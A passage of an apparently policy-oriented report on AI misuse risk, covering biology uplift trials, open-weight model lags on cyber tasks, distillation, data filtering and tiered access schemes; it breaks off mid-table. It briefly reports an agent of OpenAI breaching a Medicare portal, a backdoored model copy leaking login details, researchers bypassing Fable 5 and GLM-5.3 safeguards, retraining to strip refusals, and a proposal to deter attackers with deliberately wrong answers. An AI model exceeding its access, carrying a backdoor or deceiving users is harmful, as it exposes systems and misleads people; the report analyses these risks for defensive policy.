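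From June to August 2025, the participants could work in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. They had five tasks, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. Nobody taught them the techniques. They got a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory, and a list of supplies that included some they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

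Each task had a measurable standard, such as the share of cells still alive, and an easier milestone for partial progress. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff testing them did not know which group they came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was how many people finished the three middle tasks, called the core sequence. An association of AI companies helped fund the trial, but registering the main outcome in advance left little room to pick a convenient one afterwards.

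### Four successes against five

Four people in the AI group finished the core sequence, and five in the internet group did.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these three differences is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the researchers made many comparisons, which makes it likelier that at least one would look significant by luck. Two other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded with the cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached that step.

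Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned to use. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI makes no difference. At 0.74, people with AI would succeed about a quarter less often than people without it, and at 2.62, more than two and a half times as often. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true ratio lies between these two figures. Since that range includes 1, the trial does not establish whether AI helped, though the model gives a chance of about 85 per cent that it helps at least slightly.

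### What so few successes can show

There were only nine successes in total, so a few people could have changed which group did better. If three more members of the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1 per cent, against 6.6 per cent for the other group, and that difference would not have been significant either.

The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Biologists and people with good forecasting records, whom they surveyed separately, expected 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the share who finished from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting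 a tripling, which would have raised the share to about 17 per cent. So the trial would probably have missed a near-doubling in the number of capable novices but caught a much larger effect.

The result is still useful. In an account for METR, a researcher who helped run the trial notes that it surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The trial also shows roughly how well novices do without AI, a question people had argued about for years.

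### Where the novices got stuck

Advice has no effect until a person carries it out, and that person may lack the skill, materials, time or persistence. An AI model can describe what healthy cells look like, but the novice has to judge whether the cells under the microscope are healthy and move them without contaminating them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

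The participants had at most 156 hours. Cells take days to grow, so a mistake could set them back most of a week. Although the researchers paid by the hour and promised a bonus for finishing, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A real attacker might be more determined, work for years and have friends to help. But the trial gave participants a working laboratory, and an attacker would have to find the equipment and materials without attracting attention. The participants also did each task separately, and some tasks were simplified. The figure of about 5 per cent therefore does not mean that one novice in twenty could make a dangerous virus.

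A novice may also not know what to ask, or may fail to notice when an answer is wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while the internet group came to think it would have helped them more. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

Bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of those 56 had ordered several pieces and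 then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and 4 more used the wrong method.

That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did (41 per cent). If 56 people had started with a sound plan and the same 12 had succeeded, the success rate would have been only 21 per cent, and poor laboratory skills would have looked like a much bigger obstacle. Some of the 31 people with unworkable plans might have failed anyway, and the AI was not necessarily at fault for every wrong choice. Still, about two thirds of the people who requested materials and failed had started from a plan that could not work.

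The results of the cell task also suggest that hands-on skills are less of a barrier than many people assume. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because biologists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that was too small to give a statistically significant result. Its participants had never worked in a biology laboratory.

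### Larger gains on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with only the internet were about 5 per cent accurate, and those with AI just over 17 per cent. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the difference in accuracy. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

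Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. Here too, the models often did better alone than with a novice. Nearly 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

Most of the models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the two studies' results probably differ because of the tasks, though the participants and scoring differed too. AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Much of AI's benefit may come from finding the right source and explaining it, which helps less once someone has the source.

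Writing an attack plan falls somewhere between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only a search engine. Most of the authors work for Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the AI's help. A gain from using the AI counted only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used the AI from the start and for people who used it to improve a plan they already had.

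Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the smallest gain of the four. The experts rated the model's instruction as good as an expert's in at most a fifth of the biology cases, compared with about two thirds of the chemical and radiological cases. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the grades are only experts' guesses about what would work.

The newest trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, is much smaller. The AI developer Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either its new model, Beam, or a rival's model, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gives novices material help. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small trial in which one participant's result was far from the others. The trial also had no group that used only the internet, so it is better evidence of whether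 Beam is worse than Kimi K3 than of whether either is dangerous. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Experts, newer models and robots

The laboratory trial is reassuring mainly about beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI advice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trained biologists, including the professional scientists whom Anthropic banned, also have most of the hand skills that the novices lacked. METR calls for trials with experts but warns that they are harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define in research that nobody has done before.

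So far, the best evidence on experts comes largely from the developers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model does not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It considers a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

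Anthropic's judgement is compatible with the trial's result because the two concern different people and models about a year apart. But the judgement is harder to check, since Hong and colleagues published their success rates and uncertainty, while Anthropic's word "significantly" could cover almost any size of effect. Anthropic's view of less skilled users has also changed. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats that model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

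Newer models also give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial, and that they handle badly worded questions better. Novices in a repeat of the trial might therefore gain more from AI advice, though they would still have to do the work by hand.

That last obstacle is shrinking too. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for biology agents, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. On a larger scale, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, where it helped to design more than 36,000 experiments. In six months the project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 per cent. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how people chose the problem, set the limits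 and improved some of the materials, while GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments and the laboratory carried them out. A novice with access to such a laboratory would not need manual skill, so it matters whom these laboratories accept as customers.

Current agents are still poor at deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the company behind the test had based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents understood earlier experiments well and often needed only a one-sentence hint to do better. A novice usually could not supply the hint that an expert could, which is another reason to expect experts to gain more from AI.

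### How much a refusal prevents

If a refusal works perfectly and the user has no other AI to turn to, it brings the user's chance of success back to what it would be without AI:

Share of successes prevented = 1 − (1 ÷ uplift)

Here uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that 66 of every 1,000 people who attempt a harmful project would succeed without AI, the same rate at which the internet group finished the core sequence.

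| Uplift | Successes with AI | Successes that a refusal prevents | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end of the trial's interval) | 49 | None, and 17 more people succeed | None |
| 1.42 (the trial's estimate) | 94 | 28 | 30% |
| 2.62 (high end) | 173 | 107 | 62% |
| 5 (hypothetical) | 330 | 264 | 80% |

The share prevented would be the same even if far fewer than 66 people could succeed, which is likely when nobody provides them with an equipped laboratory.

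Refusals hinder students, doctors and biologists just as much when the uplift is small. An uplift of 1.42 is therefore a weak reason to refuse requests across broad areas of biology, though it could be enough if each attack might kill thousands. An uplift of 5 is a much stronger reason. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

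Uplift also varies by subject and by user, so refusals can vary too. After the Amazon study, the developers trained the model not to give the kinds of radiological help that had made a difference, and they updated its filters. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The developers had no comparable reason to restrict biology for novices. But for Mythos 5, Anthropic's judgement about well-resourced actors supports strict limits on advanced biology, even if beginners gain little from the model.

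Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, because someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. The laboratory trial incidentally showed that wrong advice can waste weeks of a novice's time. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that a provider that gave wrong answers on purpose would also mislead honest scientists whenever it misjudged them. A student who is refused at least isn't given false information, so deliberate deception seems a bad choice, except perhaps where the provider is nearly certain that the user intends harm.

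Providers can't wait for trial results before deciding how much to refuse. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and building safeguards before the results show they are needed. It thinks a provider could tolerate a somewhat higher risk for the few months between trials, because the provider can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model if a trial goes badly. A provider can't do that for a model people have already downloaded.

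## Open-weight models, which no provider can switch off

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai published the parameters of its model GLM-5.2, the numbers learned in training that determine how it answers. Hugging Face used this model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after hosted models had blocked its requests. An attacker can download the same model, and Z.ai can't withdraw either copy.

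### What publication does to each measure

Developers train a model to refuse requests by adjusting its parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can train it further on examples in which it complies, which takes far less computing power than building the model did. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that retraining or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its skills intact, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026). A bank that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore make it refuse less. Classifiers are separate programs,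 so whoever runs the model can leave them out.

The developer can't monitor use either, because the requests never reach it. Some companies host open-weight models for customers, and they can review use and close accounts as Anthropic does. But a customer who loses an account can move to another host or run their own copy.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access to it. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working, and it has no control over copies that other people have altered. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a copy of a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. When triggered, the copy disclosed a software project's login details. A person who downloaded such a copy would have an agent that could act for whoever planted the backdoor.

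All of this applies whether a downloaded model answers questions or takes actions. If GTG-1002 had run a downloaded model on its own machines, its agents could have worked the same way and no provider would have seen them. The advantage people claim for autonomous agents over tools therefore comes from hosting by a provider.

Autonomy probably makes misuse worse when no provider hosts the model. A novice who gets advice from a downloaded model still has to carry it out, and the laboratory trial showed that people often fail at that. A downloaded agent removes much of this obstacle when the work is done on a computer, and nobody monitors it. Among downloaded models, then, tools in human hands look safer than agents, even if the reverse is true of hosted models.

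### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI matched each of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with an earlier hosted model that did about equally well, and counted the months between their releases. The same kind of comparison had given a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

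The institute first tested the models on 70 separate tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model on cyber tasks, so its lag on this test was longer than seven months. The headline range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

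The simulated networks had nobody defending them, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-run company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It rated the model's overall ability level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months since January 2026. For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated about four months, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese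 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Two careful estimates of the lag for the same model can thus differ by two or three months, about as much as the narrowing that AISI reported. The claim that the lag is around half a year or less is safer than the claim that it is shrinking.

AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not match that jump. CAISI reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent.

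GLM-5.3 came much closer. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's runs of the same test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in making the Chinese model look dangerous, but the American government's tests also ranked it as the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks so far. Hosted models had improved by then. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks set by the security firm Irregular, and that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

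### How long a ban can matter

Suppose an open-weight model matches a hosted model's capability some months after the hosted model's release. If the provider bans a user in the meantime, the ban can keep that capability from the user only until the open model appears:

Months withheld = lag in months − months between the hosted model's release and the ban

If the ban comes after the open model, it withholds nothing that the user can't download.

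| | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused from the day of release | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Banned after 1 month | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Banned after 3 months | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Banned after 6 months | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The last column is for people who have only an ordinary computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for a normal laptop. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the leading models within a year. A user willing to rent a server can run larger models without that wait.

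These figures are upper limits, because a banned user may find another hosted model sooner, as the chikungunya platform's customers could. They also depend on the task. Anthropic banned GTG-1002 in September 2025, two months before it released Opus 4.5. By April 2026 DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate tasks, and by June GLM-5.2 matched it on the simulated network, a test closer to what the group's agents did. If those tests are a fair guide, the ban denied GTG-1002 its previous level of help for about nine months at most.

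The ban also kept the group away from newer versions of Claude. As long as the ban lasts and other providers also refuse access, the group stays several months behind everyone who can use the best hosted models. This delay helps if defenders use it to find and fix flaws, which is the point of the adaptation buffer Toner describes. But if a hospital needs ten months to replace a vulnerable system and the lag is four months, the hospital is exposed for six.

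Defenders may have less time than they expect. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The lag probably helps defenders even less in biology, because preparing for a new disease can take years. However, AISI cautions against applying its cyber estimate to other subjects.

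A broad refusal also loses much of its value once open models catch up and can do the same work, because it then mostly hinders honest customers who would rather stay with their provider. It still stops careless people who don't look elsewhere, so providers need not drop every such refusal, but they should review each one whenever a strong open model comes out.

### Copying a model through its answers

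Distillation can also copy a hosted model's abilities, even if its parameters never leave the provider. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with it. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

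That is only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. The requests also looked ordinary. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-supported conclusions. As with GTG-1002, the evidence was in the pattern of activity. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from accounts that behaved alike.

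Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Monitoring worked well in this case, but bans were much less effective because the developers reached Claude through resellers that controlled large numbers of accounts, in one instance more than 20,000 at once, and replaced each account that Anthropic closed.

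In February 2026 Anthropic announced better detection, stricter checks on new accounts and more information sharing with other companies. These steps evidently did not end the practice, because operators affiliated with Alibaba ran their much larger campaign months later.

Copying matters more when the copier publishes its model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, because everyone then gets some of Claude's ability, while the scientists whom Anthropic banned kept what they had learned to themselves. Copying may also shorten the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones, though nobody outside these companies knows by how much. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for limits on chip exports, but it gives no measurement of how much the copied answers improved any model.

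The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on building attacks. If so, one likely reason is that a developer copying a model can collect only the answers it gives, and hosted models refuse many requests for attacks. Refusals would then slow the spread of dangerous abilities even where bans fail.

### What a developer can do before publishing

Because retraining can remove a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

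The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on the subject they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly as much text as 2,000 long books. They resisted more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

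The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. This is a serious limitation of filtering for agents, which can look things up while they work. It also means filtering protects best against people who couldn't have found or understood the material themselves.

The models were also small; GLM-5.3 has nearly fifty times as many parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering still works as models grow, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed individual words rather than whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective with size, and their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. That model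 was still much smaller than the leading ones, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Filtering seems best suited to biology, where much of the dangerous material is in specialised texts. It would probably work less well for hacking, because finding flaws in code takes much the same skill as writing or repairing code, and few programmers would want a model without that skill.

Another approach is to find out how dangerous the model could become before publishing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in a test described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed that someone would retrain the model for harm, so they trained one version on biological threats with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. Both remained weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that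 the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both subjects. The retrained gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the state of the art among them much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

Retraining an open model to remove its refusals and then testing it is much better than checking how often it refuses, because it measures what the model can do without them. But the company that wanted to publish the model also ran the test, and other people may find better ways to retrain it years later, when nobody can withdraw it. The comparison with existing open models has a further weakness. If each release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can increase greatly over many releases. A fixed ceiling, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this if the company keeps to it.

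Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 before publication too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. That added about half a month to a lag of at least four months. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques never got past the safeguards of Claude models with their protections on. Stronger refusals would have stopped more of the casual users, but anyone able to retrain the model could have removed those refusals.

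### The case for publishing

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders need open models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who secure their own systems. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that people can fix the flaws they see in open models. Such fixes may help less than they do in ordinary software, because the users who most need to install a repaired model may not want it.

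Open weights also help researchers. AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the parameters, and the experiments on data filtering would have been impossible without it. Open models are also cheap. A long run of the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Small security teams benefit from the low price as much as criminals do.

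Privacy is another strong argument for open models. A hospital that runs one on its own computers can summarise patients' records without sending them to anyone, so it doesn't have to trust a company's promise about who will read them.

The argument for open models that bears most directly on misuse is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks this is the clearest reason for them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A company that can cut off a scammer can also cut off a newspaper, and a government can press it to do so. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns of a "top-down approach" that could let governments interfere with access to information. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the provider or the government later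 decides.

This protection is partial, because the strongest models still run on their providers' servers and few people own the servers that the largest open models need. Open models would therefore make people less dependent on a company or government that has the best agents, but would not prevent it from misusing those agents. They also give the same independence to a small group that wants to poison a city's water supply.

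The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the law would let the companies cooperate on security without breaking competition rules. Independent evaluation would address the complaint that developers test their own releases. But the institute also wants these models to outperform the Chinese ones, and stronger open models give more capable help to everyone, including people with harmful aims. The institute admits that the range of models both strong enough and safe enough is narrow.

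Releasing a model that is no more capable than those people can already download adds little danger, so the benefits to researchers, hospitals and defenders should usually be enough to justify it. There is more reason to wait when a model would be the first open one with a dangerous new ability, because its developer can still publish it a few months later but can't take it back once it is published.

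## Restricting actions or restricting information: access to cyber capabilities

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can offer most of the model's abilities to everyone and the dangerous ones only to people it trusts. It must then decide what to block for everyone else. A student, a network manager or a thief might ask how intruders move from one computer to another inside a company's network. An information-level refusal limits which subjects the model may explain, so the model turns all three away. An action-level restriction limits what the model may do, with which tools and on whose systems, so the model answers all three but tries the technique only on a network the user has permission to test.

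Restricting actions should stop fewer honest people than restricting information, because many people have good reasons to learn how hacking works but almost nobody has a good reason to break into a stranger's network. A provider can apply rules about actions only to an agent, since it can't control what a person does with an answer. If the rules work, they are an advantage of agents over AI tools that only give advice.

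### Two schemes for the strongest models

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra found flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself.

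The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber work. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Other software checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may then be able to review the action, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes halt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

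Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name them. Others apply through that programme, which OpenAI calls Daybreak. According to OpenAI, it had these levels at the end of November:

| | Who can have it | What OpenAI loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing |
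| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Refusals on several general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Refusals on Astra and other general models, for work such as authorised break-in tests, plus access to specialised cyber models |

An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, which a thief cannot copy like a password. Organisations must describe their security work and say which account they will use. After approval, an administrator must still switch on the looser settings for particular staff or projects. The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, accepts requests sent with an access key only from approved internet addresses. This restriction would have stopped a criminal who stole a customer's key and used it from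 elsewhere, as the suspected ShinyHunters group did, but not one who sent requests from inside the customer's network.

OpenAI does not include "Zero Data Retention" with approval, but customers can arrange it separately. Customers may use Daybreak only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. This rule restricts actions, but OpenAI makes customers responsible for following it. Customers also may not share their access, except that security companies can build the models into products and services for their own clients, under an expansion described in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI must then rely partly on those companies to know who the clients are.

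Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards. In June, it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone, with classifiers that sent requests about biology and hacking to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. The system notified users when it did this, which was in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, launched alongside it, is the same model without the cyber safeguards. It went first to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers who already had an earlier version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic has since released version 5.1 of both models.

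Anthropic planned a separate scheme for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards and keeps the cyber ones. This seems a sensible refinement, because a virologist's credentials are irrelevant to whether she should have help with hacking. Anthropic did not explain in its June announcement how it checks who applicants are.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services, and logs each time a staff member reads any of it. It doesn't train new models on the data and deletes almost all of it afterward. An investigation as quick as the ten-day one into GTG-1002 would fit within that period. But OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, and by then a 30-day record would have been deleted.

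Both schemes ease the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, but they burden honest people who don't qualify. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, and that OpenAI made a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders.

OpenAI had said in September that defenders would get Astra's advanced abilities through Daybreak Blue once the first testers had used them. By the end of November, Blue users got looser refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had approval for Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in hospital software was therefore still using the public version. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, attackers may have something close to Astra in the first half of 2027, and the head start helps only defenders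 who can use its advanced abilities before then.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the June launch, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

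The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others who have the Amazon report could check. If Anthropic is right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers but took the whole model away from honest customers.

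The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

The episode shows that a provider can cut off access only crudely when it doesn't know who its users are. A company with verified accounts could have cut off only the people named in the order. This supports identity checks, but it is a weak reason to require them of everyone, since millions of ordinary users would have to submit a passport to guard against a rare order.

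To get the model back, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This widened what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks although it knows they are probably innocent. Because of the margin, anyone who gets slightly past the classifier is likely to reach something harmless, and Anthropic thinks the Amazon researchers reached nothing worse. A wider margin makes the refusals harder to defeat but blocks more requests from honest programmers.

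### Five ratings for a cyber request

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that providers rate a request by what it would do instead of guessing the user's purpose. Most of them work at Irregular, a security firm, and the UK's AI Security Institute partly funded the work. They found that three leading models refused or complied with the same task depending on how the request was introduced. The task was to collect files that probably held passwords and then delete the record of doing so.

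The framework has five ratings. Security experts wrote sample requests, rated them while ignoring any stated purpose, and added or changed ratings whenever two requests scored the same but seemed to deserve different answers. In one request rated on the final version, the user wants the AI to search a record of network traffic for signs of intruders. In another, the user wants it to log in to a company's computer and encrypt the system files, which would stop the computer working.

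| Rating | What it measures | Search for intruders | Encrypt system files |
|---|---|---|---|
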